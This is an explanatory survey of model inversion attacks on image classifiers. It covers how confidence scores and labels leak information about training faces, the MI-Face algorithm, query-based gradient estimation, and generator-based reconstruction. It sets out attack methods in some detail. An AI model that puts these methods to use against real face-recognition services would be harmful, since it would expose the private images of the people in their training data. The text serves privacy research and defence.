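# Model inversion from confidence scores and from labels alone: how much each output reveals about training images

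## What a classifier returns and what an attacker tries to recover

Model inversion is a privacy attack on machine-learning models. The attacker has access to a model but not to its training data, and works backwards from the model's outputs or parameters to find out what that data looked like. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of more than 130 papers, traces the idea to work on drug dosing by Fredrikson and colleagues in 2014. Researchers have since extended it to images, text and graphs. With images, the usual target is a face-recognition classifier trained on photographs of identifiable people.

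Model inversion differs from membership inference, a better-known privacy attack in which the attacker already has a record, such as a photograph, and wants to know whether it was in the training set. In model inversion, the attacker has no such record and wants to produce one.

The operator of a classifier that identifies people can choose to return a confidence score for every person on the classifier's list or only the name of the best match. How much the scores help an attacker depends partly on how the classifier computes them and partly on what the attacker wants to recover.

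### From photograph to label

A computer represents a colour photograph of a face, 64 pixels wide and 64 high, as 12,288 numbers, three for each pixel. A classifier trained on photographs of 1,000 people passes those numbers through many layers of arithmetic and produces 1,000 raw scores, one per person. These scores are called logits, and together they form the logit vector. A higher logit means a better match, but logits have no fixed scale and can be negative.

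The softmax function turns the logits into confidence scores, which are positive and add up to one. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for person $i$ and $p_i$ is the score. Suppose the classifier covers only five people, A to E, and a photograph produces the logits 4, 3, 1, 0 and −1.

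| Person | Logit | *e* to the power of the logit | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 54.60 | 0.6931 |
| B | 3 | 20.09 | 0.2550 |
| C | 1 | 2.72 | 0.0345 |
| D | 0 | 1.00 | 0.0127 |
| E | −1 | 0.37 | 0.0047 |

Dividing each entry in the third column by the column's total, 78.77, gives the scores. The label is the name with the highest score, here A, without the score itself.

Adding 10 to every logit makes them 14, 13, 11, 10 and 9. Every entry in the third column grows by the same factor, $e^{10}$ or about 22,026, and so does the total, so the factor cancels in the division and the scores don't change. Different logit vectors can therefore give the same scores, but only if they differ by a constant. The logarithms of the five scores are −0.37, −1.37, −3.37, −4.37 and −5.37, which are the original logits minus 4.37. Anyone who has the complete, unrounded scores can recover the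 logits this way, up to an unknown constant added to all of them.

Yang, Chang and Liang (2019) applied this in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*. They were training an inversion model, a network that turns output vectors back into images, but raw scores gave worse results than they wanted. So they took the logarithm of each score and let training determine the constant. Rounding can make this impossible. E's score rounds to 0.00 at two decimals, and zero has no logarithm.

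Reducing the scores to a label discards far more information. Suppose a second photograph of A produces the logits 4, −1, 0, 1 and 3. The label is again A, and A's score is again 0.6931, but the runner-up is now E instead of B. An attacker can tell the two photographs apart only from the full scores. Even with 1,000 people to choose from, a label carries at most about ten bits.

Some outputs fall between the full set of scores and the label alone. Yang and colleagues note that when a classifier has thousands of classes, most scores are tiny and a service may reasonably release only the top five or ten. They model this by keeping the largest scores and setting the rest to zero. Keeping two scores from the table would leave 0.6931, 0.2550, 0, 0 and 0.

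### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel to raise A's score. An attacker with score access can submit any image and see its confidence scores or logits. An attacker with label-only access can also submit any image but sees only the label.

Online services usually keep their model parameters private. Han, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks*, give Amazon Rekognition as an example. Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, say that a service built for ordinary users doesn't need to show confidence scores either, so they consider label-only access the more realistic assumption.

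Each level of access includes the weaker ones. An attacker who sees scores can keep only the label with the highest score and run a label-only attack, so the best possible attack with scores is at least as good as the best possible attack with labels. A particular score-based attack may still do worse than a label-only attack if it uses the scores poorly.

In this literature, "black-box" usually means that the attacker sees confidence scores. Han and colleagues and Kahla and colleagues both use the term this way, and treat white-box and label-only attacks as separate categories. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) uses the more explicit "confidence-based black-box". But Fang and colleagues count both scores and labels as black-box, and so do Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion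 Assessment Pipeline*. As a result, Kahla and colleagues' attack, BREP-MI, is listed as label-only in the tables of Han and colleagues and as black-box in the survey by Fang and colleagues. Many authors also call scores "soft labels" and labels "hard labels".

### One photograph or one person

"Model inversion" also covers two goals. In image reconstruction, which Yang and colleagues call data reconstruction, the attacker already has the classifier's output vector for a specific image and tries to recover that image. In class reconstruction, which they call training class inference, the attacker tries to produce a picture of what a class looks like, which for a face classifier means what a person looks like.

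In image reconstruction, the attacker knows the vector $F(x)$ that the classifier $F$ returns for a hidden image $x$, and looks for the most plausible image $\hat{x}$ with $F(\hat{x}) = F(x)$. In class reconstruction, the attacker has no vector to match and looks for the most plausible image that gets a high score for the chosen class. "Plausible" means likely to occur among ordinary pictures of the same kind.

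Obtaining $F(x)$ is the hard part of image reconstruction, because someone has to submit the photograph to the classifier and the output vector has to reach the attacker. Yang and colleagues point to people who use face-rating apps and post their results on social media. Han and colleagues object that attackers can rarely obtain such vectors.

A photograph reconstructed from a classifier's scores need not be a training image. A person who sends a selfie to an app and posts the scores exposes the selfie, which may not be in the classifier's training set. Image reconstruction recovers a training image only if someone has run that image through the finished classifier and the output has leaked. Yang and colleagues tested their method on both training images and images the classifier had not trained on.

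An attacker can reconstruct a class using only its name and query access to the classifier, without a leaked vector. The result reflects the training data, because A's training photographs shaped the classifier's response to A, but it is a likeness and may not match any existing photograph. Chen, Kahla and colleagues (2020) stress in *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* that a face classifier maps many images to one name. These images show the same person with different poses, expressions and hair. When Yang and colleagues reconstructed classes, the faces consistently looked straight at the camera, although the training photographs showed people from various angles.

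The two goals are easy to confuse because one tool can serve both. An attacker can give an inversion model an invented vector, with 1 for A and 0 for everyone else, and treat the resulting picture as a portrait of A. Kahla and colleagues used Yang and colleagues' method this way as their baseline for attacks with access to scores. A poor portrait in that test is weak evidence of how well the method recovers an image from a real output vector.

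### Auxiliary data and generators

Few settings of 12,288 numbers look like a face, and many of the others still get a high score for A. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) showed this in *The Secret Revealer* with an older attack that adjusts pixels directly. The deep classifiers assigned the attack's images to the intended people, but the images were meaningless patterns.

Attackers get around this with auxiliary data, which are public images of the same kind as the private ones, showing other people. These images contain nothing specific to A, but they show where eyes and noses go and how light falls on skin, which rules out most of the meaningless patterns.

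To recover images, the attacker can submit each public photograph to the target model (the classifier under attack), record the output vector, and train an inversion model to reconstruct the photograph from the vector. The inversion model then works on a leaked vector whose photograph the attacker has never seen.

Most attacks on classes instead use a generator, a network that turns a latent vector (a fairly short list of numbers) into a realistic image. The attacker usually trains it as half of a generative adversarial network, or GAN. The other half, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the generator's images from real photographs, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator cannot distinguish from them. After training, almost any latent vector gives a face, so the attacker can search latent vectors instead of raw pixels for a face that the target model assigns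 to A.

### The face test bed and its measures

Most of the 64-by-64 experiments use three collections of celebrity photographs: CelebA, FaceScrub and PubFig83. Researchers divide each collection by person. They train the target model on the private people and the generator on the public people, so no one appears on both sides. They crop each photograph to the face and shrink it to 64 by 64 pixels. Kahla and colleagues and Han and colleagues use the same division:

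| Dataset | Images | People | Private people | Public people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 202,599 | 10,177 | 1,000 | 9,177 |
| FaceScrub | 106,863 | 530 | 200 | 330 |
| PubFig83 | 13,600 | 83 | 50 | 33 |

The private part of CelebA holds 30,027 images of 1,000 people, or about 30 per person. *Rank Matters* (2024) specifies that these are the people with the most pictures. Han and colleagues' three target models, all standard network designs, correctly identified the person in between 88% and 91% of CelebA test images.

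Yang and colleagues instead used greyscale images, trained the target model on all 530 people in FaceScrub, and took CelebA as auxiliary data after removing 296 celebrities who appear in both. Many newer attacks work at 224 by 224 pixels with ready-made generators, but some papers, such as *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025), still use the small format.

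Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that a separate evaluation classifier assigns to the intended person. Researchers train this classifier on the same private people as the target model but usually give it a different design. The target model cannot do the grading itself, as an example from Chen and colleagues shows. They ran Zhang and colleagues' attack on a classifier that covered only the handwritten digits 0 to 4, using images of 5 to 9 as auxiliary data. When they tried to reconstruct a 0, the attack tended to produce a 6. The target model labelled the result 0 because it had no class for 6, but an evaluation classifier trained on all ten digits did not.

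Kahla and colleagues report an attack accuracy of 75.67% for 300 people from CelebA, or 227 recognised faces. On PubFig83, with 50 people, each face changes the accuracy by two percentage points. As a control, Zhang and colleagues generated faces from public data without using the target model. The faces looked real but attack accuracy was zero, so the generator does not supply the identity. The evaluation classifier is a substitute for a human judge, and Han and colleagues concede that it may be an imperfect one.

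The auxiliary data affects attack accuracy considerably. Public and private people in the table come from the same collection, with the same photographic style and cropping, which few real attackers could count on. When Kahla and colleagues trained their generator on FFHQ, a separate collection of faces from Flickr, attack accuracy fell from 75.67% to 46% on CelebA but rose from 66% to 80% on PubFig83. They attribute the rise to the variety of faces in FFHQ, since PubFig83 has only 33 public people to learn from.

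KNN distance, short for K-nearest-neighbour distance, measures how close a reconstruction comes to a real private photograph. The evaluation classifier converts each image into a list of features, which are the outputs of its second-to-last layer. Writing $\phi$ for that conversion, the distance for a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ of person $y$ is

$$d(\hat{x}) = \min_{x \in X_y} \lVert \phi(\hat{x}) - \phi(x) \rVert_2$$

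where $X_y$ is the set of private images of $y$. Researchers average this over all reconstructions, and lower is better. A photograph shifted by a few pixels keeps much the same features, so the measure suits class reconstruction, where there is no single correct picture. In image reconstruction there is one, and researchers can compare it with the result pixel by pixel.

The KNN distance has no natural unit. *Unstoppable Attack* (2023) treats comparisons as meaningful only within one evaluation classifier, and published figures support this. Zhang and colleagues reported a KNN distance of 2,099 and an attack accuracy of 28% for their attack on a VGG16 classifier for CelebA. For the same attack on the same design, Chen and colleagues reported 1,773 and 21%, and Han and colleagues 1,694 and 18.5%. A lower distance should indicate a better attack, yet accuracy fell along with distance from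 paper to paper.

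## The first attacks by Fredrikson and colleagues

### Guessing a genetic marker

Warfarin is a drug that prevents blood clots, and the right dose can be ten times higher for one patient than for another. Part of the difference is genetic, so medical researchers have published models that predict a patient's dose from age, height, weight and other background, plus two genes called VKORC1 and CYP2C9. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) used such a model in reverse, to infer which version of a gene a patient has. Their attacker can query the model and knows the dose the patient ended up on and some of the patient's background.

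VKORC1 comes in three versions in their data: G/G, A/G and A/A. The attacker fills in the patient's record three times, once with each version, and asks the model for a dose each time. The best guess is a version that is common and that also makes the model predict something close to the real dose. If other entries in the record are unknown too, the attacker goes through every combination of them and adds up the results. In symbols, the attacker picks the version $v$ with the largest value of

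$$\sum_{x:\,x_t = v} \pi(y, f(x)) \prod_i p_i(x_i)$$

The sum covers every complete record $x$ that fits what the attacker knows and has gene value $v$. The prior $p_i(x_i)$ is how common the value $x_i$ is among patients. The factor $\pi(y, f(x))$ is the probability that the patient's real dose is $y$ when the model predicts $f(x)$. For a linear model, this probability follows a bell curve as wide as the model's typical error, which researchers often publish with the model.

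In an example with invented numbers, a patient takes 26 mg a week, the model's typical error is 8 mg, and the attacker knows everything except the gene.

| Version | Share of patients | Predicted dose | Fit to 26 mg | Share × fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 30% | 42 mg | 0.135 | 0.041 |
| A/G | 36% | 33 mg | 0.682 | 0.245 |
| A/A | 34% | 24 mg | 0.969 | 0.330 |

Without the model, the attacker would guess A/G, the most common version. With it, the best guess is A/A, which has a probability of about 54%.

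Fredrikson and colleagues trained their model on 2,644 patients. Always guessing the most common version of VKORC1 was right 36% of the time. The attack was right up to 58% of the time, only about five points below a model they had trained specifically to predict the gene. For CYP2C9, neither the attack nor the specially trained model did better than guessing the most common version.

The attack was only 3 points more accurate on the training patients than on 853 others, so most of what the attacker learned came from the general link between gene and dose. The attack therefore also exposes people who never contributed data. It resembles image reconstruction more than class reconstruction in that it targets one person's record and starts from a number that belongs to that record.

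An attacker can try every value of a gene that has three versions, but can't try every possible photograph. The faces that Fredrikson's group attacked a year later are 92 by 112 pixels, or 10,304 unknown values. If each pixel could only be black or white, the number of possible images would have more than 3,100 digits. With 256 shades of grey, just four unknown pixels allow 4.3 billion combinations. The priors wouldn't help much either, because they give the frequency of each value separately, not which pixel values occur together in a face.

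### Survey answers from decision trees

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) looked for a way around this in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*. They began with decision trees from BigML, a company that hosts models for customers. A decision tree sorts people into groups through a series of questions and predicts the most common answer in each group.

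One tree used 16,127 responses to the General Social Survey, a large American survey, to predict how happy people were in their marriages. The attacker knew a respondent's other answers and tried to infer whether the person had watched a pornographic film in the past year. When the 2014 attack used only the tree's labels, 38.8% of its "yes" guesses were right. BigML also let customers download some trees with the number of training respondents in each group. A tree's confidence scores come from these counts, and an attack that used the counts was right every time it guessed "yes".

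It rarely did so, however. About a fifth of respondents, some 3,200 people, had answered "yes", and the attack found 0.7% of them, a little over 20. The label-based attack found 1.0%. On a smaller survey of 332 people, both attacks found 21.1% of the "yes" answers, but the counts raised precision from 85.7% to 100%.

These results don't show how much confidence scores help on their own, because the more precise attack also had white-box access to the whole tree. Mehnaz, Li and Bertino (2020) later designed attacks that need only queries and confidence scores. Like the earlier attacks, these infer one missing answer about a person whose other answers the attacker knows.

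### MI-Face

For faces, Fredrikson and colleagues replaced the exhaustive search with a gradual one. Their algorithm, MI-Face, needs only a person's name and a classifier that returns a confidence score for that name. To reconstruct person A, it works as follows:

1. Start with an image $x$ in which every pixel is zero.
2. Compute the cost, $c(x) = 1 - F_A(x)$, where $F_A(x)$ is the classifier's confidence score for A. The cost falls as the score rises.
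3. Compute the gradient of the cost, $\nabla c(x)$, which has one entry per pixel.
4. Change all the pixels at once by a small amount in the direction that lowers the cost, which gives $x - \lambda \nabla c(x)$. The step size $\lambda$ was 0.1.
5. Run the result through a clean-up function, which can remove noise or sharpen edges.
6. Repeat from step 2, up to 5,000 times, but stop early if 100 steps bring no improvement. Keep the image with the lowest cost.

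The cost function can also include a term for anything else the attacker knows, such as a blurred photograph of the person. When the attacker has only the name, this term is zero.

The simplest classifier in the study, softmax regression, has no hidden layers. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get A's logit, so it has one weight per pixel for each person. Writing $w_j$ for person $j$'s weights and $p_j$ for that person's score, the gradient of A's score is

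$$\nabla p_A = p_A \Big( w_A - \sum_j p_j w_j \Big)$$

Each step of MI-Face therefore adds some of A's weights to the image and subtracts an average of everyone's weights. A's weights already look something like A, because training adds A's photographs to them and subtracts other people's, in varying amounts. A few steps are enough to copy this composite into the image.

The other two classifiers were a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer of 3,000 units and a stacked denoising autoencoder with hidden layers of 1,000 and 300 units. The attack used the clean-up function only on the autoencoder, where it searched over the 1,000 values in the first hidden layer instead of over pixels. At every step it turned those values into a picture, removed noise, sharpened the picture and converted it back.

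Fredrikson and colleagues trained all three models on the AT&T face database, which has ten black-and-white photographs of each of 40 people. They trained on seven photographs per person and held back the other three. The last two columns give averages for reconstructing one face with white-box access.

| Classifier | Hidden layers | Error rate | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 0 | 7.5% | 5.6 | 1.4 seconds |
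| Multilayer perceptron | 1 | 4.2% | 3,096 | 21.6 minutes |
| Denoising autoencoder | 2 | 3.3% | 4,729 | 11.5 minutes |

### Whether people recognised the faces

To judge the results, Fredrikson and colleagues hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a reconstruction next to five photographs and either picked the matching person or answered that the person wasn't there. The right person was present in 80% of the line-ups, in a photograph that the classifier had not trained on. Because workers had to recognise the person rather than a particular training image, the experiment tested class reconstruction.

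With softmax regression, 75% of all answers were correct, and workers picked out the right person up to 87% of the time when that person was in the line-up. The paper also reports close to 95% for "skilled" workers, but it defines them as those who completed at least five tasks with at least 75% accuracy, so the high figure is partly due to selection.

Workers did worse with the other two classifiers. The paper shows their rates only in a bar chart, but states that they were at least twice the rate expected from guessing, which is about one in six. Softmax regression made the most classification errors of the three models but produced the clearest faces. The perceptron's reconstructions showed only faint outlines of the features, and the autoencoder's were considerably blurrier than those from softmax regression.

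The small, uniform database also helped the attack. *Robust or Private?* (Mejia, Gamble and colleagues, 2019) repeated it on the AT&T faces and found that it worked only for people whose pose and position varied little between photographs. This fits the way softmax regression stores a face, since adding together photographs of A looking left and A looking right produces a blur.

### The cost of working without gradients

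An attacker with access to scores but not parameters can still estimate gradients. The attacker makes one pixel slightly brighter, then slightly darker, and compares A's score in the two cases. This takes two queries per pixel, or 20,608 for one step of MI-Face. At 70 milliseconds per query, the figure Fredrikson and colleagues use, one step takes about 24 minutes.

The perceptron needed about 3,100 steps for one face, which comes to 64 million queries and 52 days. The autoencoder needed 4,700, which comes to 97 million queries and 79 days. These times agree with the 50 to 80 days reported in the paper.

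Softmax regression takes far fewer queries and far less time to attack because the attack needs so few steps. Fredrikson and colleagues found that estimated gradients gave faces that looked identical to those from exact gradients. Each step takes about 20,600 queries and 24 minutes, which *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) gives as the figures for a whole face. At the average of 5.6 steps, a face would take about 115,000 queries and a little over two hours.

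MI-Face uses only one of the 40 scores that each query returns. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* describes an attack that needs fewer queries. It first copies the classifier and then runs MI-Face on the copy. The classifier has 412,160 weights, and 41,216 queries produced a copy whose scores differed from the original's by around a thousandth. The attacker could then reconstruct all 40 faces without further queries. By the paper's count, attacking the original directly would have taken about 800,000 queries.

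This way of estimating gradients fails without scores. Slightly brightening or darkening one pixel almost never changes the label, so nearly every entry in the estimated gradient is zero and the image stays as it is. Fredrikson and colleagues wrote that recovering a face from labels alone "would seem impossible", and they tested rounding the scores as a defence on the same principle. Their remark holds for MI-Face but not for every attack, since Kahla and colleagues' BREP-MI needs only labels.

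### Why MI-Face fails on deep networks

Most modern image classifiers are deep convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns and combine them over many layers. In *Deep Models Under the GAN*, Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017) called model inversion "notoriously ineffective" against these networks. They pointed out that a deep network can confidently label images that look nothing like the class, and that the attack's search may end at one of these images.

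Zhang and colleagues confirmed this on three deep face classifiers covering 1,000 celebrities. Even with white-box access, MI-Face had an attack accuracy of zero on all three. On the VGG16 classifier, its images had an average KNN distance of about 2,398, compared with 2,369 for control faces that Zhang and colleagues generated without using the classifier. By this measure, the attack's images were no closer to the intended person than the control faces were. MI-Face's accuracy was 40% on a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, but only 14% on a chest X-ray classifier with seven classes, which is what guessing would give.

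In these failures the score rises as intended, often very quickly. Mejia and colleagues showed this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They started from a plain grey image and followed an ordinary deep network's gradient for "bird". After three steps the network classified the image as a bird. By the end the image's bird logit was 150, compared with an average of 11 for training photographs, but the image was full of repeating fractal patterns.

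Mejia and colleagues then attacked a network of the same design that had gone through adversarial training, which means training on images with small changes chosen to cause mistakes, so that the network learns to resist them. This search took 1,136 steps to reach the label "bird", and the result looked more like a bird. When they gave this picture to the ordinary network, its bird logit was only 21. An attacker who follows the ordinary network's score would therefore move away from the better picture and towards the patterns.

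*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* offers a geometric explanation. From any realistic image, only a few directions of change lead to other realistic images. The paper measures how much of the gradient lies along those directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. If realistic images can vary in $k$ independent ways and have $d$ pixel values, a random direction scores about $\sqrt{k/d}$, which is 0.09 when $k = 100$ and $d = 12{,}288$. Gradients from ordinary deep classifiers scored only slightly higher than random directions, so nearly all of each attack step makes the image less realistic. Attacks worked better on classifiers that the researchers trained to have gradients more closely aligned with the realistic directions.

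*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) supports the link with adversarial training. It finds that recent defences against model inversion work because they unintentionally make classifiers rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that tiny changes to an image can disrupt. But *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that adversarially trained classifiers leak far less than their robustness would predict, so Mejia and colleagues' result may not carry over to newer attacks.

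MI-Face uses almost no information about what a face looks like. At most, its clean-up function removes noise and sharpens the image, and Yang and colleagues consider simple rules of this kind too limited to describe real images. The deep classifiers did contain usable information about the people in their training data. When Zhang and colleagues searched with a generator instead of over raw pixels, attack accuracy on the same three classifiers rose from zero to between 28% and 46%.

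## What one output vector reveals about the image behind it

A label is almost useless for recovering one specific photograph, because an accurate classifier returns the same label for nearly every photograph of the same person. The full set of scores changes from one photograph to the next, and researchers have recovered recognisable images from it.

### How many bits an output can carry

The number of different outputs a classifier can return limits how much any one of them can reveal. FaceScrub covers 530 people, so a label carries at most $\log_2 530$ bits, or about 9. If a service returns all 530 scores as 32-bit numbers, the output takes up 16,960 bits. If it returns only the $m$ largest scores, the limit is $32m$ bits for the values plus $\log_2 \binom{530}{m}$ bits to identify the people they belong to.

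| Output | Upper limit in bits |
|---|---|
| Label | 9 |
| Label with its score | 41 |
| 10 largest scores | 389 |
| 50 largest scores | 1,835 |
| 100 largest scores | 3,566 |
| All 530 scores | 16,960 |
| For comparison: a 64-by-64 greyscale image | 32,768 |

These limits count the bits needed to store a vector, and real vectors carry far less information. Only about a quarter of all 32-bit floating-point numbers lie between 0 and 1, so each score can carry at most about 30 bits. No photograph produces most of the remaining combinations of scores.

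The scores also move together. A classifier's last layer computes every logit from the same list of features, $h$, as a weighted sum plus a constant:

$$z_j = w_j \cdot h + b_j$$

If $h$ has 100 entries, the 530 logits can vary in only 100 independent ways. Suppose an attacker can distinguish 16 levels in each, which gives four bits. The vector then yields 400 useful bits, about 2% of its limit but 44 times as much as a label.

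The last digits of a score depend on details as small as the noise in the camera's sensor, and no inversion model can turn those digits back into a picture. But an attacker who already has a set of candidate photographs can use the digits to check whether one of them produced the leaked vector, by submitting each photograph to the classifier and looking for an exact match.

### What the losing scores encode

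Taking logarithms of two people's scores and subtracting gives

$$\log p_B - \log p_C = (w_B - w_C) \cdot h + (b_B - b_C)$$

Each such pair fixes one weighted sum of the features, so 530 scores provide up to 529 independent equations about $h$. A label provides only the 529 inequalities between A's logit and the lower logits of the other classes. Every photograph that the classifier assigns to A satisfies those inequalities, so the label can't distinguish between them.

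The features include anything that helped the model tell people apart during training, and some of them vary between photographs of the same person. If most of B's training photographs show him in profile under stage lights, a profile shot of A may give B a slightly higher score than a frontal shot would. A photograph in which A looks like C may also raise C's score slightly. Hundreds of losing scores together can reveal the pose, the lighting or a resemblance, though no single one is enough.

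The training objective doesn't require a classifier's output to retain any detail about an image beyond its class. Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* that a classifier could fit its training data perfectly after discarding everything else. Only experiments can show how much detail real classifiers leave in their outputs.

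### Training a network to reverse a face classifier

Yang and colleagues attacked a fairly small network with four convolutional blocks and two more layers. They trained it on 80% of their FaceScrub images, and it identified 85.7% of the rest correctly. For each auxiliary photograph $a$, the attacker converts the scores $F(a)$ back into logits, and the inversion model $G$ expands these step by step into a 64-by-64 picture. The attacker trains $G$ to reduce the squared difference between the picture and $a$, summed over the pixels. Reconstructing a hidden photograph takes a single pass through $G$ and no further queries.

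The conversion to logits matters because softmax pushes the lower scores towards zero. In the five-person example from the first section, D and E had logits of 0 and −1 but scores of 0.0127 and 0.0047, so a difference of 1 became a difference of 0.008. An inversion model working from raw scores would have to learn to respond to differences that small. Yang and colleagues attribute the poorer results with raw scores to this shrinking of the differences.

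The classifier has no class for anyone in the auxiliary photographs, so it can only score them by how much they resemble the 530 people it was trained on. From these photographs, the inversion model learns to turn a pattern of resemblances into a face, and it can then do the same for the private people. Yang and colleagues found the same with handwritten digits. They trained a classifier on five digits and an inversion model on the other five, and the inversion model still reconstructed the classifier's digits fairly accurately.

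The auxiliary images do have to be of the same general kind as the images being reconstructed. When Yang and colleagues trained the inversion model on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles instead of faces, the reconstructed faces were poor. They suggest that the classifier extracts little useful information from such images, so the inversion model learns little from the classifier's scores for them.

The variety of photographs used to train the inversion model also matters. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues assumed an attacker who trains the inversion model only on the classifier's own training photographs. The model's average error on new photographs was 0.1072. Adding CelebA to the training photographs cut the error to 0.0083, about a thirteenth as much. This is likely because a classifier gives unusually confident outputs for photographs it was trained on, so an inversion model trained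 only on those outputs does poorly on the less certain vectors that new photographs produce.

### Fewer scores, more generic faces

The squared-error loss determines what the inversion model does when many photographs fit the same output. For a given output $v$, the picture with the smallest expected error is the average of all auxiliary photographs that produce $v$:

$$G(v) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,a \mid F(a) = v\,]$$

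If $v$ is only a label, this is the average of all the photographs the classifier assigns to that person. If $v$ contains more scores, fewer photographs match $v$ and the average is closer to the hidden photograph.

Yang and colleagues tested this by keeping only the $m$ largest scores of each vector and setting the others to zero. They trained a separate inversion model for each value of $m$, using auxiliary vectors truncated in the same way. An inversion model trained on full vectors produced meaningless images when $m$ was small, presumably because its training data had included no vectors consisting mostly of zeros.

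They tried $m = 10$, 50, 100 and 530 scores on the face classifier. With matching training, the faces were recognisable at every value, but they were more generic and lacked detail at the lower values. One hidden photograph shows a face from the side. Its reconstruction was a frontal view with 10 or 50 scores and a side view with 100.

The scores that restored the side view must have been very small. All scores add up to one, so the 51st largest can't exceed 1/51, or just under 2%, and for a confident classifier it is usually far lower. Most photographs in the auxiliary set are frontal, so an average over many of them will be frontal. With only the top 50 scores, that average apparently still included too many frontal photographs.

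However, this is only one photograph, and separately trained inversion models can differ for other reasons. The preprint shows the results as pictures and gives no error value for each $m$, so readers can't use it to estimate how much each additional score contributes. The work also appeared at a security conference, with an additional author and a new title, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), *Neural Network Inversion in Adversarial Setting via Background Knowledge Alignment*.

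In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues trained classifiers on 10, 50, 100 and 530 people and gave the attacker all the scores. The reconstructions became more accurate as the number of people grew, and with few people they were again generic. So a complete vector from a classifier that covers few people can reveal less than a partial vector from one that covers many.

At $m = 1$ the attacker has only the winning class, so the attack reconstructs the class rather than an individual image. Yang and colleagues trained an inversion model on vectors that contained only the highest score. Given just the class, it produced one generic face per person, unconnected to any particular photograph. Later researchers tested these faces with evaluation classifiers and found that they were also poor likenesses of the person.

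### Photographs of ordinary objects

Computer-vision researchers developed the technique of training one network to invert another before it was used as an attack. They wanted to find out what each layer of a network retains. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015), Dosovitskiy and Brox trained networks to turn features back into images, without needing gradients from the network under study. Their method recovered colours and the rough positions of objects, but the images were too smooth. In *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), they attributed the smoothness to the averaging caused by a squared-error loss.

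To fix this, they added two terms to the loss. One compares images by the features that a neural network extracts from them instead of pixel by pixel. The other comes from a discriminator, as in a GAN, and penalises unrealistic images. They used this method to invert layers of AlexNet, an early deep classifier, including the last layer, which contains the logits. The reconstructions preserved colours, textures and the coarse layout of the scene. But Teterwak and colleagues judged that a person could identify the object in only about half of the eleven published examples.

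Teterwak and colleagues suspected that the logits contained more information than the inversion method had recovered. They used classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 everyday categories. They trained a generator that takes the 1,000 logits and 120 random numbers as input. A discriminator takes an image and a logit vector and evaluates whether the image looks natural and whether it fits the vector. Because this loss doesn't reward averages, the generator produces one sharp image instead of a blurred mixture.

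At a quick glance, the reconstructions conveyed much the same information as the originals. Colours, textures and general backgrounds were usually right. The generator often got other things wrong:

- whether the scene was the right way round or mirrored
- the exact positions of objects
- the number of objects, such as the players in a hockey scene
- the details of the background

Teterwak and colleagues link the first two to how the classifiers were trained. Training routines commonly mirror and shift the images at random, which teaches a classifier to ignore orientation and position. When the researchers kept the logits fixed and changed only the random numbers, the generator often mirrored the image left to right but never turned it upside down.

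A sharp image can also contain invented details. In one reconstruction from a standard classifier, a red T-shirt came back purple with a different design. A blurred average at least shows which details couldn't be recovered, whereas a GAN replaces them with plausible ones.

Teterwak and colleagues asked four people to compare pairs of reconstructions with the original, using 64 images per comparison. The viewers judged the new method closer than Dosovitskiy and Brox's in 87.5% of cases when both methods inverted the same classifier. The older method scored slightly better on LPIPS, an automatic measure of visual difference, at 0.3092 against 0.3138, where lower is better. Teterwak and colleagues attribute this to the older method's loss, which closely resembles LPIPS.

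They also fed the reconstructions back into the classifier. When a standard ResNet-152 had classified the original image correctly, it gave the reconstruction the same label 49.3% of the time. That is far above chance for 1,000 categories, but sharing a label is the weakest requirement for a match, and about half of the reconstructions failed it.

Viewers preferred Teterwak and colleagues' reconstructions from an adversarially trained ResNet-152 to those from a standard one in 76.5% of cases. Fredrikson and colleagues' MI-Face also produces better pictures from adversarially trained networks, but possibly because such networks have more useful gradients. Teterwak and colleagues' generator never uses the classifier's gradients, so their result suggests that the outputs themselves contain more visual detail.

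Reconstructions of misclassified images were about as faithful as those of correctly classified ones. The label alone would have misled an attacker about what such an image showed, but the logits still contained information about its content.

### Logits compared with confidence scores

These experiments used logits, but a public service is more likely to return confidence scores. Softmax, which converts logits to confidence scores, cancels any constant added to all the logits. To test what that constant encodes, Teterwak and colleagues raised or lowered all logits together and observed how the reconstruction changed. With the adversarially trained classifier, the shift mainly affected contrast and sharpness. Brightening a photograph also shifted all of its logits by a corresponding amount. Both effects were weaker with the standard classifier.

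An attacker with complete, unrounded scores loses little, because the subject, pose and setting depend on differences between logits, which the scores preserve. Yang and colleagues' inversion model uses a single constant for all photographs, so it can't recover the lost information, and its reconstructions may be somewhat too bright or too dull.

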